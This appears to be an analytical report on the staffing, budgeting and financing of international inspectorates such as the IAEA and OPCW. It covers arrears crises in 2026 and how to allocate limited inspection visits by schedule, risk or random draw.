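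If the IAEA had time to change the number of inspectors, a better figure would be the cost of the three inspection divisions, about €23,000 per activity. The full cost is higher than €57,000, because adding a proportional share of the agency's €94.6 million budget for policy, management and administration brings that figure to about €73,000. This excludes voluntary contributions and work the regular budget doesn't fund.

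Someone deciding whether to cancel a trip next month should therefore use the travel cost, while someone founding a new inspectorate needs the full cost. The IAEA's safeguards department uses a more detailed cost model to estimate what safeguards cost in each state and to compare ways of inspecting.

### How many inspectors the IAEA has

In *Funding crisis leaves UN nuclear watchdog begging for resources*, published in The Korea Times, John Tilemann, a former chief of staff to two heads of the IAEA, and John Carlson write that "some 800" inspectors carry out almost 3,000 activities a year. The figure of 800 appears to cover the whole safeguards department, because the more than 14,000 calendar-days in the field that Nuclear Engineering International reported for 2023 would come to only about 18 days per inspector, travel included.

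The budget also suggests that the 800 include other staff. If salaries take up 70% of the verification budget, the same share as in safeguards spending in 2018, they come to €120 million. At €150,000 per person, that pays for 800 people in total, including the analysts, technicians and laboratory staff.

The three inspection divisions receive 40% of the verification money. If they also have 40% of the staff, about 320 people work in them. The number of inspectors could be lower, because some of these people would be managers and assistants who do not inspect. It could also be higher, because the laboratories and the instrument section probably spend a larger share of their money on equipment, which would leave the inspection divisions with more than 40% of the staff.

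Divided among 320 people, 14,000 calendar-days come to about 44 each, less than half the 100 field days assumed for the hypothetical inspectorate. At 44 days each, that inspectorate would need about 197 people instead of 96, and its budget would rise from €51 million to nearly €90 million. Because the result depends so heavily on field days per inspector, a planner should take that number from travel records rather than assume it.

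The IAEA has a policy against paying safeguards inspectors' salaries with voluntary contributions, according to the trade newsletter WTTL's summary of a US Government Accountability Office report. The regular budget therefore limits the number of inspectors, even when donors would pay for more equipment or for outside experts.

Pay rises can reduce that number further. The Director General has capped staff costs at 75% of the budget, and they are already at 74%. If the budget stays the same, average staff costs can rise by only about 0.9% before the agency has to cut posts or exceed the cap.

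### Recruiting inspectors and getting them accepted

New money takes a long time to produce inspections. If an inspectorate needs nine months to advertise a post, choose a candidate and wait for that person to move, and then trains the recruit for six months, as the IAEA does, 15 months pass before the recruit can start inspecting. For a class of 11, the inspectorate pays five and a half years of salary during the course, while the recruits carry out no inspections. Experienced inspectors may also have to leave the field to teach.

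Some international organisations limit how long their staff may serve, partly to give more nationalities a turn. With a limit of seven years, an inspectorate of 320 would have to replace at least 46 people a year, which is more than four classes of 11. One such class a year would sustain an inspectorate of only 77. A tenure limit also removes people who know particular plants well. Ordinary departures also take knowledge away. In 2018 the IAEA helped supervisors identify the critical knowledge held by 24 people leaving the safeguards department, so that it could be kept.

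A trained inspector still can't work in a country until its government agrees. Under the model agreement, the Director General sends the government the inspector's name, qualifications, nationality and grade. The government then has 30 days to accept or refuse. It can later ask the agency to withdraw an inspector it has accepted, as Iran did in 2023. The agreement requires governments to issue visas "as quickly as possible" but sets no deadline.

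The total number of inspectors can therefore be misleading. Suppose an inspectorate has 100 inspectors, but one country has accepted only eight of them. If the plan for that country takes five inspectors' worth of field time and the government refuses three of the eight, nobody is left to cover illness or time off. Hiring 20 more people doesn't help until the government accepts some of them. A planner should keep a list of accepted inspectors with valid visas for each country, and ask for more acceptances than the plan requires. Unannounced inspections especially need this, because an inspector who first has to apply for a visa gives the government warning.

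### How understaffing first shows

An understaffed inspectorate has good reason to keep up its number of visits, which member states see every year, so it is more likely to cut the inspector time spent on each visit. At the plant with 100 drums, it could send one inspector instead of two for a two-day visit. If checking records and seals takes one of those days, the inspector can measure only ten drums. The chance of finding a diversion of one significant quantity then falls from about 90% to 67%, although the plant still receives 12 visits a year.

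Work at headquarters can also fall behind before the number of visits drops. If analysts take two months to review the footage from a plutonium store, the inspectorate can't meet a one-month timeliness goal, even if the cameras recorded everything. Late sample results have the same effect. An inspectorate can also postpone training and instrument maintenance for a year or two without making fewer visits.

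The published number of calendar-days per activity could reveal shorter visits. From 2017 to 2018, the IAEA's inspections, design checks and complementary accesses rose by 6% in total, from 2,843 to 3,011, while its days in the field fell by 1%, so the average dropped from 4.8 calendar-days per activity to 4.5. Overstretched staff could explain the drop, but so could better trip planning or faster instruments. In 2018 the agency tested a neutron detector for fresh fuel that worked four times as fast as the older type. It also made 31% more complementary accesses that year, which an agency short of inspectors would probably have cut. The rounded figures for 2023 give about 4.7 days, so the decline did not last.

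Member states could judge this better if they saw the days on site for each type of facility, how many items inspectors planned to measure, and how many they measured. A growing gap between planned and completed measurements would show that inspectors were running out of time, even in a year when they made every planned visit.

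## Setting the budget and deciding who pays

A planner may work out that an inspectorate needs 96 posts and €51 million a year, but its member states decide how much it gets. At the IAEA, they decide every year how much the agency may spend and how to divide the bill.

### From draft to vote

The IAEA plans its work two years at a time, but its Statute requires the Board of Governors to submit a budget to the General Conference every year. An amendment to allow two-year budgets needs acceptance by two thirds of the members, and only 61 of 178 had accepted it by July 2023, according to the IAEA's *The Agency's Budget Update for 2025* (2024). Member states can therefore reopen the budget halfway through a two-year programme.

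For the 2027 budget, the secretariat, the agency's permanent staff, wrote a draft, which the Programme and Budget Committee discussed informally on 6 February 2026. The *G-77 and China statement* (2026) from that meeting gives the first response of the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries that was still studying the draft. The committee formally considered the draft on 4 and 5 May. The Board then recommends a budget, and the General Conference, where every member has a seat, votes on it in September.

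The Board has 35 members and needs a two-thirds majority to set the amount of the budget, so 12 members can block it if all vote. In the General Conference each member has one vote, and under the IAEA Statute financial decisions need two thirds of those present and voting. If all 180 members voted, 61 could block the budget. The Conference can also send the budget back to the Board with recommendations, but it can't write a bigger one itself.

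No single state has a formal veto, but in practice members look for a figure that everyone will accept. In the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5* (2026), EU governments warned that repeated zero nominal growth means real cuts and will eventually damage the agency's work, but they supported the 2027 draft "in the spirit of consensus". The Group of 77 (2026) also accepted the two-year budget, which it described as a significant compromise that fell below what it considered necessary.

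These two groups include most of the agency's members, so a larger budget may well have had enough votes to pass. But if the biggest contributors reject the amount and withhold their dues, the agency has less money to spend even though its approved budget is larger.

### Who pays how much

The IAEA bases each state's share of its budget on that state's share of the United Nations budget, which broadly follows national income. Its *Scale of Assessment of Member States' Contributions towards the Regular Budget* (2025) sets out the adjustments for 2026. The United States, the largest payer, has a base rate of 25% instead of the 22% it pays at the UN, so the agency can multiply most other states' percentages by about 0.96. The 21 states on the UN's minimum rate of 0.001% keep that rate, and each owes no more than about €4,400 a year.

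The same method gives an estimate of China's share. *Regular Programme Contributions* (2026), from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization, lists China's rate as 20.006% on a scale that also follows the UN's. Multiplying by 0.96 gives about 19.2% at the IAEA. With the American share of 25%, the two countries provide about 44% of the regular budget, close to the 45% that Tilemann and Carlson give in The Korea Times.

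The IAEA splits the bill into €172.4 million for safeguards and €266.6 million for everything else, because poorer states get a discount, called shielding, on the safeguards part only. In 1990 a working group of IAEA members agreed that every state has a duty to help pay for safeguards, and that shielding should depend on a state's ability to pay.

Shielding is ending under a timetable that the General Conference adopted in 2003. The agency still classes 122 states as shielded, but many of them already pay their full share. Only the last group of shielded states gets a discount, paying 88% of their base rate for safeguards. Another 26 states pay the full rate, and the remaining 32 cover the shortfall from the discount.

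A state in the last group with a base rate of 0.1% pays about €418,000 in 2026 instead of €439,000. If the discount shrinks in equal steps over the 25-year timetable, it will disappear in 2032. Findlay (2016), in *What Price Nuclear Governance?*, argued for ending shielding altogether, and little of the discount is left. The political effect of ending it could be larger than the financial one, because poorer states have more reason to vote against an increase in safeguards once they pay their full share of it.

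### Trading inspections for technical aid

Many governments value the IAEA more for its help with cancer care, farming and power than for its inspections. The agency pays for much of this help, which it calls technical cooperation, from a separate fund of voluntary contributions. Member states set a target for the fund each year, and the draft target for 2027 is €98 million.

Members negotiate the regular budget and the targets for the aid fund together, and for 2024–2025 a single working group dealt with both. The Group of 77 wants the targets to rise in step with the regular budget, including any adjustment for prices. It also wants the regular budget to give equal importance to safety, safeguards and promoting nuclear technology.

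The verification share of the budget has barely changed in two decades. According to the Arms Control Association, it was 39% in 2007, or just under $145 million out of about $370 million. In 2026 it is again 39% of the operational regular budget. Safeguards therefore take less than half of the regular budget, although Iran's mission to the UN in Vienna (2026) has complained that they take most of it.

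The link makes extra inspection expensive. To add €10 million for verification while keeping it at 39% of the operational regular budget, members have to raise that budget by about €25.4 million, or 5.8%. If the aid target of €98 million rises by the same percentage, members pay another €5.7 million, for a total of about €31 million.

This balance depends on bargaining, however, and the aid target can fall relative to the regular budget. For 1990 the General Conference approved a regular budget of $162.8 million and an aid target of $45.5 million, according to *IAEA General Conference deals with nuclear safety, environmental issues*. The target was 28% of the regular budget then and is 22% in the 2027 draft.

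Nuclear security, the protection of material from thieves and terrorists, has been part of the same bargain. World Nuclear News' *Bumpy road to budget deal* describes how Western governments got some security costs moved into the regular budget when voluntary contributions covered 95% of security costs. Developing countries would have preferred more money for technical cooperation. The shift was small, and in 2026 about 85% of the security programme's needs are still outside the regular budget.

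### From zero real growth to zero nominal growth

In the 1960s the main Western contributors to the UN system began consulting on how to hold down costs as membership expanded. Tilemann and Carlson write that this alliance, the Geneva Group, started to impose zero real growth in the 1980s, regardless of what each organisation did. The policy was in place at the IAEA by 1985, when a US delegate told the agency's General Conference that his government remained committed to zero real growth. He also wanted international organisations to absorb as much inflation as they could, which goes further than that policy.

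The safeguards budget still grew a little at first. Kessler (1989), in *Zero-Real Growth Budgets and External Support*, explains that the agency freed money for inspections by finding efficiencies and dropping low-priority programmes. By 1989 these measures had stopped working, and the safeguards budget had not gained purchasing power for several years, while the amount of nuclear material and the number of plants kept rising.

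The ceiling held until 2003. That July, in a speech reproduced by the Acronym Institute, Director General Mohamed ElBaradei thanked the Board for the first budget in a decade and a half to reflect real needs. Most of the increase went to verification. The budget came with a "package" of related issues, and the General Conference adopted the timetable for ending shielding the same year. The two decisions were probably connected, with rich states agreeing to pay for more inspections and poorer states agreeing to carry more of the cost.

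It was an exception. In 2009 ElBaradei asked for an 11% increase and got 2.7% on top of inflation. For 2023 the members approved a revised budget that made up for part of a sharp rise in prices. The 2025 budget returned to zero real growth, rising 2.2% to cover inflation, and the 2026 budget included no increase for inflation.

### For and against a ceiling

The states that pay the most have a reasonable complaint about voting. The 21 states on the minimum rate have 21 votes in the General Conference and together pay 0.021% of the base scale. Without an agreed limit, a majority could approve spending that other states would mostly pay for. A common growth rule is also easy to apply, and it spares governments from judging every programme of every organisation they belong to.

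A tight budget can also force useful savings. Between 2022 and 2025 the IAEA cut a net 47 full-time posts, mainly by simplifying administration. It also absorbed €4.8 million a year in higher energy costs. Shea (2006) judged in *Financing IAEA Verification of the NPT* that the agency's funding arrangements had provided enough to sustain its programme. He put spending on verification under the Non-Proliferation Treaty at about $120 million a year, tiny compared with national defence budgets.

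Findlay accepts that the IAEA is one of the better-run UN agencies but argues, according to Inter Press Service, that the capped budget harms its work in several areas. A UN panel called the agency an "extraordinary bargain" in 2004, but its low cost does not mean it can do everything its members expect.

An agency with no spare capacity can respond to a large emergency only by leaving other work undone. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, the IAEA diverted about 200 people from their normal work and ran its emergency centre around the clock for 54 days, according to Findlay's *Sustaining the nuclear watchdog with a grand budgetary bargain* (2016).

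Much of the disagreement is about how long savings can continue. Under zero real growth, productivity has to rise as fast as the workload. Under zero nominal growth, it also has to make up for inflation. If the workload grows by 2% a year and prices by 3.8%, an agency has to get nearly 6% more from each euro every year. Agencies make the easy cuts first and can make each of them only once. The IAEA's recent record does not suggest that it can sustain such gains. It identified savings of €10.7 million for 2022–2023, €6.8 million for 2024–2025 and €4.4 million for 2026–2027.

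A budget ceiling also applies equally to optional and compulsory work. The IAEA can postpone a conference, but it has no right to stop inspecting a country because the money has run out. The EU pointed out in May 2026 that the agency's legal obligations under safeguards agreements will probably need more funding as the amount of nuclear material and the number of facilities increase.

### The 2026–2027 decision

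The secretariat's first draft for 2026–2027 proposed zero real growth, with a price adjustment of 3.8% in each year. Member states agreed on zero nominal growth instead, and the IAEA put the reduction at €51.0 million over the two years. This is more than twice 3.8% of €442.1 million (€33.6 million) because the first year's increase would have carried over into the second.

| Year | Budget without adjustment | Budget with 3.8% a year | Difference |
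|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | €442.1 million | €442.1 million | – |
| 2026 | €442.1 million | €458.9 million | €16.8 million |
| 2027 | €442.1 million | €476.3 million | €34.2 million |

The unadjusted 2027 figure appears in both the original plan and the draft update that the committee considered in May 2026. The Group of 77 accepted that draft on condition that it set no precedent against future price adjustments. The General Conference was to make the final decision in September.

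The 3.8% combines 2.0 percentage points for forecast euro area inflation with a 1.8-point "correction factor", which appears to make up for earlier price rises that the forecasts missed. The 2027 budget will buy 7.2% less than the 2025 budget did if costs rise by 3.8% a year, but 3.9% less if they rise by only 2.0%. The €51.0 million gap between the approved and proposed budgets may therefore be larger than the new cost increases the agency has to absorb.

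If the gap falls evenly on all programmes, verification gets €6.5 million less than proposed in 2026 and €13.3 million less in 2027. If a post cost €150,000 in 2025, as assumed earlier, and salaries rise by 3.8% a year, €13.3 million would pay for about 82 people in 2027, a tenth of the roughly 800 in the safeguards department. The agency would more likely spread the loss over vacancies, travel and equipment, which would make it harder for outsiders to see.

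The effect lasts beyond 2027. If members return to zero real growth in 2028 but start from €442.1 million, the budget stays €34.2 million a year below the original path, at 2027 prices. By the end of 2030, the total gap would be about €154 million. Closing the annual gap would take a one-time increase of 7.7% on top of inflation, nearly three times the real increase of 2009. If members instead kept the budget frozen until 2030 while costs rose by 3.8% a year, it would buy 17% less in 2030 than in 2025.

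### Choosing where the money comes from

An inspection body that cannot raise its regular budget has to look for other funding or do less. Each source of funding gives a different party influence over the inspectors.

| Source of money | Effect on independence | Predictability |
|---|---|---|
| Assessed contributions | Payers cannot choose which inspections they fund, but large ones can press for a lower total | Amount known in advance, date of payment less so |
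| Voluntary contributions | Donors can choose what to support | Low, because donors can stop |
| Payment by the inspected state | Inspectors depend on the state they are checking, unless a third party holds the money | Income follows the work and ends with it |
| Special fund for an added task | Depends on how many states contribute | Low, unless states pay in for several years at once |

Assessed contributions suit permanent costs such as inspectors' salaries. A formula sets each state's share, so no government can attach conditions to it. The IAEA also bills its members partly in dollars, about 14% in 2026, to match the currencies it spends and limit losses from exchange-rate changes. The main weakness is late payment, made worse by a scale that assigns nearly half the total to two states.

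Voluntary contributions already cover part of the gap between the IAEA's needs and its regular budget. The agency estimates that its verification programme needs €223.7 million for 2026. The regular budget provides €172.4 million, including €1.0 million for capital investment, which leaves €51.3 million, or 23%, without regular funding. *Navigating the IAEA Budget Process* (2023), a guide from the Vienna research centre VCDNP, shows that the unfunded part of the agency's overall budget had grown since 2018.

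Donors can reduce their contributions quickly. According to the Group of 77, voluntary contributions made up 34.7% of the agency's revenue in 2025 but were 5.1% lower than in 2024. This fall of about €13 million accounted for most of the €15.9 million drop in total revenue.

Voluntary funding also shifts decisions from the Board to the donors. Tilemann and Carlson describe governments that insisted on tight regular budgets and then paid separately for the programmes they considered vital. This let them save money on other programmes while gaining influence over the ones they cared about. The United States has run a support programme for safeguards since 1977. Such support has given the agency equipment and expertise it might otherwise lack, and the rule against paying inspectors' salaries with voluntary money limits the risk of donor influence. But a donor that pays for a particular instrument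 or study still influences what the agency gets better at detecting.

Making the inspected state pay looks fairer, since the state that creates the work covers its cost. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state that owns chemical weapons pays to destroy them and also pays for the OPCW's verification, unless the organisation's Executive Council decides otherwise. The OPCW loses this income when the last stockpile is gone, even if it wants to keep the experts. The IAEA expects to recover only €1.5 million this way in 2026 from states under safeguards agreements, less than 1% of its verification budget.

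UNMOVIC, the UN's inspection commission in Iraq, received 0.8% of the revenue from oil that Iraq sold under UN supervision. The UN held the money in its own account, so Iraq paid for the inspectors but could not punish them by withholding payment. UNMOVIC's income still depended on how much oil Iraq sold and at what price. The method worked only because Security Council sanctions already controlled Iraq's exports, and few governments would accept such terms voluntarily.

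New tasks raise a different problem because they can arrive in the middle of a budget period. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for sanctions relief, and the IAEA took on the monitoring (Congressional Research Service, *IAEA Budget and U.S. Contributions*, 2016). In August 2015, Yukiya Amano, then the Director General, estimated that this work, including the additional protocol in Iran, would cost €9.2 million a year. That equals about 5% of the verification budget for 2026. Removing the price adjustment takes more than €9.2 million from the verification budget in 2027 alone.

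The extra money needed to monitor the Iran nuclear deal was a small amount for the governments that had negotiated it, but the IAEA could not count on it in advance. World Politics Review's *Responsible for Verifying Iran Nuclear Deal, IAEA Lacks Reliable Support* describes a special session of the agency's Board, held mainly to find emergency money for extra inspections in Iran. Long-term monitoring needs trained staff on contracts, and annual pledges are a poor basis for hiring them. States that ask an inspectorate to verify a new agreement could avoid this problem by writing the cost and each party's share into the agreement.

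Findlay proposed an endowment and a nuclear emergency fund to make the agency's finances more stable. An endowment pays out only its investment income, so it has to be large. At a return of 4% above inflation, it would take €230 million to cover €9.2 million a year permanently, and nearly €1.3 billion to cover a yearly gap the size of verification's €51.3 million shortfall in 2026. An emergency fund only has to last until members agree on regular funding. Two years of monitoring on the scale of the Iran deal would cost €18.4 million, about 4% of one year's regular budget.

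## Keeping inspections going when states pay late or withhold dues

An approved budget gives an inspectorate permission to spend, but the cash arrives only as member states pay their shares. The IAEA used 99.8% of its regular budget in 2025, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 2* (2026), published by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). Yet members still owed the agency €124.2 million, nearly a third of that year's assessed contributions. An agency can use nearly all of its budget and carry out its programme, but still may not have the cash to pay salaries the following autumn.

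### How long the cash lasts

Inspection bodies pay salaries every month but receive dues unevenly. According to The Spokesman-Review's *U.N. secretary general says global body is at risk of fiscal collapse* (2026), annual payments to the UN usually fall due in January, and many countries pay in instalments through the year. The US government's financial year starts in October, nine months after payment is due.

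Suppose a body spends its budget evenly over the year. Some members withhold a share s of the budget, everyone else pays on 1 January, and the body has a reserve worth a share w. Then:

months of operation = 12 × (1 − s + w)

The hypothetical inspectorate with a budget of €51 million spends €4.25 million a month. If two members that owe 44% of the budget pay nothing, the inspectorate runs out of money in late July. With a reserve equal to 10% of the budget, it runs out in late August.

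Inspection bodies usually call a reserve for covering late dues a working capital fund. The body draws on the fund while it waits for dues and refills it when they arrive. This works well if many small payers are a few months late. But if one large payer never pays, the body can't refill the fund and starts the next year without it.

An inspection body needs a reserve as large as its largest payer's annual share to get through a year without that money. At the IAEA, the largest payer is the United States, whose share is about €110 million. Covering China's share as well would take about €195 million.

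The penalty for not paying is also weak for states with large dues. IAEA members that fall more than two years behind lose their vote, and Tilemann and Carlson write in The Korea Times that this is the only sanction. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a similar rule. A state whose dues cover a quarter of the IAEA's budget could run up a debt of about €220 million, half the agency's annual budget, before it lost its vote, and a reserve worth five weeks of spending would run out long before then.

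The same rule penalizes small debtors at the UN. In January 2026 Venezuela had no vote in the General Assembly because it owed $38 million in overdue contributions. The United States owed nearly $2.2 billion but kept its vote because its debt went back only to the end of 2024. A government can also pay just enough to stay below the limit. And a state that provides a quarter of the money has influence beyond its one vote among 180.

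### The IAEA's warnings in 2023 and 2026

In 2023 IAEA Director General Rafael Grossi told the Board of Governors that members owed the agency about €220 million, up from about €97 million at the end of 2022. Of its 177 members, 44% owed money. Some of the largest contributors had not yet paid for that year, and Grossi said the agency might have to stop work within a month. It had last been in a similar position in 1995.

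The agency kept inspecting through the shortage, and its inspectors spent slightly more days in the field that year than in 2018. Particular visits may have been delayed, but the annual total shows no sign of a long interruption.

The problem returned in 2026. By June, Grossi had warned that the agency could cover its operations only until mid-August. More than half of the members had not paid, including some of the largest contributors, according to EEAS's *Board of Governors International Atomic Energy Agency* (2026). If the agency spends evenly over the year, money that lasts until mid-August covers about 62% of the budget, leaving it roughly €167 million short.

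The number of states in arrears is a poor guide to how much money is missing. The yearly dues of all the states on the minimum rate together pay for less than two hours of the IAEA's work. The United States' yearly dues are more than a thousand times that total. Tilemann and Carlson identify the United States and China as the main late payers.

By June the secretariat had already found savings, including on staff benefits, to cope with zero nominal growth, so some of the easier cuts were gone before the cash ran short. The agency kept operating past mid-August and was still open when its members met in Vienna in September, but Tilemann and Carlson described the crisis as ongoing. They list rescheduled and cancelled activities among the effects of financial uncertainty but don't name any particular inspection.

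### Late payment and withholding

Tilemann and Carlson group the United States and China together as rich states that have increasingly failed to pay the IAEA on time. The two countries' recent behaviour at the UN, where the accounts are more detailed, suggests an important difference between them.

China had paid the UN in full up to the start of 2026. In July it still owed about $430 million for the regular budget, but it had paid part of the year's bill and usually pays in instalments, according to Bloomberg's *UN, strapped for cash, warns time running out to make payments* (2026). A large enough reserve can cover delays like this.

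The United States paid the UN nothing in 2025 and $160 million in February 2026 (Amiri and Lee, 2026, *US plans to pay $850 million of the $5 billion it owes*). In August the government told Congress it planned to pay another $850 million, with $725 million for the regular budget and the rest for peacekeeping. The UN put total US arrears at about $5 billion, though the US government says it owes much less.

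If the United States owes roughly $2 billion for the regular budget, the planned payment would leave about $1.3 billion unpaid. That is less than two years of US dues at the 2026 rate, which come to about $1.5 billion, so the payment might protect the US vote even though most of the debt would remain.

The Trump administration wants the UN to make sweeping reforms in exchange for continued US support. Grossi, who was running for UN secretary-general, said in August that he did not find the withholding "illogical", according to TASS's *UN needs to rebuild trust with major donors*. He said other large contributors privately agree with much of the US criticism, but that assessed contributions are still an obligation. Tilemann and Carlson, however, call the delays at the IAEA "bullying behaviour".

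A dissatisfied government can withhold dues to press for savings it can't win by vote, but by then member states have already approved the budget. If a large payer can reopen that decision on its own, its dues become voluntary in practice, and other members lose their say over what the inspection body does.

### The OPCW's cash crisis in autumn 2026

By October 2026 the OPCW had received less than 65% of the year's assessed contributions, according to Life.ru's *ОЗХО приостановит часть работы с 1 декабря из-за долгов на €20 млн* (2026). Director-General Sabrina Dallafior warned that staff were working on emergency financial plans instead of their main tasks.

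On 23 November she told the annual conference of member states that about €20 million, a quarter of the year's budget, was still unpaid. TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026) reports that she had asked all divisions to pause operational activities from 1 December and review their plans for 2027. The organisation had also used up an €8 million reserve.

*US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026) quotes an email to staff in which Dallafior wrote that the "largest payer" had not paid its full contribution. She did not name the United States. Gregory Koblentz, an American expert on chemical and biological weapons, said that by October the United States had paid only 20% of the €17 million it owed for 2026, according to *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel, 2026).

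Prime's *США выплатили 20% от положенных взносов в ОЗХО, пишет WP* (2026), a Russian summary of a Washington Post report, gives a much larger US contribution of about $90 million. The OPCW's whole budget is €83 million, or about $91 million, so the $90 million figure appears to be the total for all members. A contribution of €17 million is about 20% of the budget, which fits the usual US share.

According to Koblentz's figures, the unpaid US contribution was €13.6 million. If the United States paid nothing more before the conference, other states owed about €6.4 million of the missing €20 million. The €8 million reserve could have covered ordinary late payments like these, but not the loss of a contribution as large as the US one.

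The US State Department has not said whether it will pay. It told the Washington Post that it supports the OPCW's mission but continually assesses whether the organisation spends American taxpayers' money responsibly. On 24 November a spokesperson declined to comment on specific contributions and said the department valued the mission and efficient use of the budget, according to Head Topics' *OPCW事務局長が財政危機を表明 米国拠出金未納が主因* (2026). Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, describes the US policy more bluntly, as a halt to funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

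The conference was due to last until 27 November, and its agenda for the first afternoon included changes to the 2027 programme and budget, according to TASS's *OPCW kicks off conference in The Hague* (2026). Reports from the first two days record no decision on how to fill the gap. Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026) reports that Dallafior had meanwhile given a second deadline, warning that if the overdue money did not arrive very soon, the organisation would have to suspend planned operations from 1 January to avoid defaulting on its financial obligations.

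### What stops first

An organisation short of cash cuts spending it has not yet committed to. It owes salaries and rent under contracts, but it can cancel next month's flights. For the OPCW, El Balad's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية قد تعلق أنشطتها في يناير 2027.. اعرف السبب* (2026) lists travel, logistics, security and equipment as the spending at risk. The December pause also covers training for member states and deployments to Syria, where inspectors are helping to deal with newly discovered chemical weapons.

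These cuts save little money for the amount of inspection work they stop. If travel accounts for 6% of OPCW spending, as it does in IAEA safeguards, it costs about €5 million a year, or €0.4 million a month. Cancelling every trip in December would then keep all inspectors in The Hague but cover only 2% of the €20 million gap.

A legal duty to inspect gives inspections only limited protection when money runs short. The IAEA's duty puts inspections ahead of conferences and training, but it does not provide the money to carry them out. Grossi warned in June 2026 that without significant payments the agency would be unable to meet its legal obligations. Financial obligations can also take priority over inspections. When Dallafior set her January deadline, she proposed stopping operations so that the OPCW could keep paying what it owed.

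None of the accounts of these crises mentions an inspection that the OPCW or the IAEA cancelled for lack of cash. The OPCW's planned pause in deployments to Syria comes closest. If the OPCW spreads its 210 industry inspections for 2026 evenly over the year, 17 or 18 will fall in December, but Dallafior did not say when announcing the pause whether it would include them. The IAEA's field activities fell by about 5% from 2024 to 2025, but the end of inspections in much of Iran in June 2025 could explain at least part of that drop.

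Even a short pause in inspections can reduce the chance of detection. If inspectors visit a plutonium plant every month and miss one visit, the gap doubles to two months, and the inspectorate misses its one-month timeliness goal. Announcing the pause publicly makes this worse, because the operator learns in advance when no inspector will come. An inspectorate that has to save money could avoid giving operators this warning by cancelling a few randomly chosen visits over several months and keeping the rest of the schedule secret.

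### Remedies and their limits

A larger reserve is the obvious remedy, but it needs funding. If IAEA members paid for a €110 million reserve on the usual scale, the United States would owe a quarter of it. That reserve would cover only one year of complete US withholding.

A smaller reserve could cover only inspections. About €34 million would keep the IAEA's three inspection divisions going for six months. Inspectors would still depend on laboratories and analysts outside those divisions, which the reserve would not fund, so some samples and camera footage would have to wait for analysis. Members would have to agree in advance that the agency may not use the money for anything else.

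Financial rules can make a shortage worse. The UN has had to return unspent money to its members, even when some of them had not paid. If members approve a budget of $100 million but pay only $80 million, and the organisation cuts its spending to match, a rule that compares spending with the approved budget treats $20 million as unspent. The organisation must then return that $20 million, although it never received it. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, criticised this effect in Capital FM's *UN General Assembly President warns of deep UN liquidity crisis* (2026). The assembly voted on 30 June 2026 to change the rule for a four-year trial. A new inspectorate could avoid the problem by counting as surplus only money it has received and not spent, but this would not make members pay.

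Gifts from other governments can help with particular tasks. In November 2026 Denmark gave more than €800,000 to the OPCW's fund for missions in Syria (Alsaidi, 2026, *Denmark contributes over €800,000 to OPCW missions in Syria*). Germany gave €1.4 million and Spain €350,000, also for specific purposes. Together the three gifts equal about an eighth of the unpaid dues, but none of them covers the shortfall in the core budget. The December pause even included activities partly funded by voluntary contributions.

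An inspectorate can therefore have money that it can't spend where it is short. In March 2026 the OPCW had €4.8 million left in a fund for helping Ukraine protect itself against chemical attacks, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Donors could agree in advance to let an inspectorate borrow from such funds for a few months. They would risk not being repaid if the late state never paid its dues.

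States that pay on time could also send the next year's dues early. This would cost them little and keep the organisation running past the end of the year, but it would leave less money to collect in the new year. It would also reduce the pressure on states that had not paid.

Tougher penalties might work on a government that values its seat. Members could take away a state's vote after one year of unpaid dues instead of two, or charge interest on late payments. But a state can respond to a penalty by leaving, and the Trump administration has already withdrawn the United States from the World Health Organization and UNESCO. If the United States left the OPCW, the other members would have to pay about 26% more to keep the same budget, and the organisation would lose its right to inspect American plants.

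Members could instead limit the share of the budget that any one state pays. With a limit of 10%, the OPCW's €8 million reserve would almost cover its largest payer's dues for a year. At the IAEA, the same limit would cut the combined share of the United States and China from 44% to 20%, and the other members would have to pay about 43% more. Many of those governments have just accepted a frozen budget, so they are unlikely to agree to pay more.

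## Spreading a fixed budget by site selection, random visits and remote monitoring

An inspectorate with a fixed budget can still choose which sites to visit and when. It can also replace some visits with seals, cameras or satellite images, and share others with a regional body.

### Fixed schedules, risk and random draws

Under a fixed schedule, inspectors visit every site in turn. This treats all operators alike and makes trips easy to plan, but operators can work out when the next visit will come. Under selection by risk, inspectors go most often to the sites where a violation is most likely or would matter most, so the method works only as well as the inspectorate can judge risk. A random draw needs no such judgement and operators can't predict visits, but harmless sites get as many visits as dangerous ones.

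Suppose a country has 20 plants and an inspectorate can afford ten visits a year. Four of the plants hold material that the government could quickly turn into a weapon. Analysts think that if the government cheats, there is a 70% chance it will do so at one of those four and a 30% chance at one of the other 16. The violation would last all year, and each visit to the plant where it occurs would have a 90% chance of finding it.

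| How inspectors use ten visits | Detection at one of the four | Detection at one of the other 16 | Overall, if the analysts are right | If the government knows the rule and picks the safest plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each plant every second year, in a known order | 45% | 45% | 45% | 0% |
| Ten plants drawn at random | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |
| The four every year, plus six others drawn at random | 90% | 34% | 73% | 34% |
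| All ten visits at the four | 99% | 0% | 70% | 0% |

The 45% figure for the fixed schedule assumes that the government ignores the schedule. Visiting the four plants every year and choosing the rest at random gives the best overall result on the analysts' own estimate. It is better than sending every inspector to those four plants, because a second or third visit to the same plant adds little.

The mixed plan does better than a purely random draw as long as the chance of cheating at the four plants is above 20%, which is their share of all the plants. But a government that knows the plan can move its violation to one of the other 16 and face a 34% chance of detection instead of 45%. The lower chance may be acceptable if the material there takes longer to turn into a weapon. If the work takes three years and inspectors make a new draw each year, the chance of detection over that time is 71%.

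Random visits also cost more in travel. An inspector on a planned trip to four neighbouring plants might spend four days on site and two travelling. Four separate surprise visits, each with two days of travel, would take 12 days, so the same money would pay for half as many visits. An inspectorate can avoid some of the extra travel by planning the trip in advance but choosing the plants at random only after its inspectors arrive.

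According to the IAEA's *Supplementary Document to the Report on The Conceptualization and Development of Safeguards* (2014), at the end of 2013 the agency was making short-notice routine inspections at 46 facilities in 13 states and had arrangements for unannounced inspections at 50 facilities in 23 states. Some operators send the agency "mailbox" declarations, which are time-stamped electronic records of their operations that they can't retract. An inspector who arrives at random can compare the plant with what the operator has already declared.

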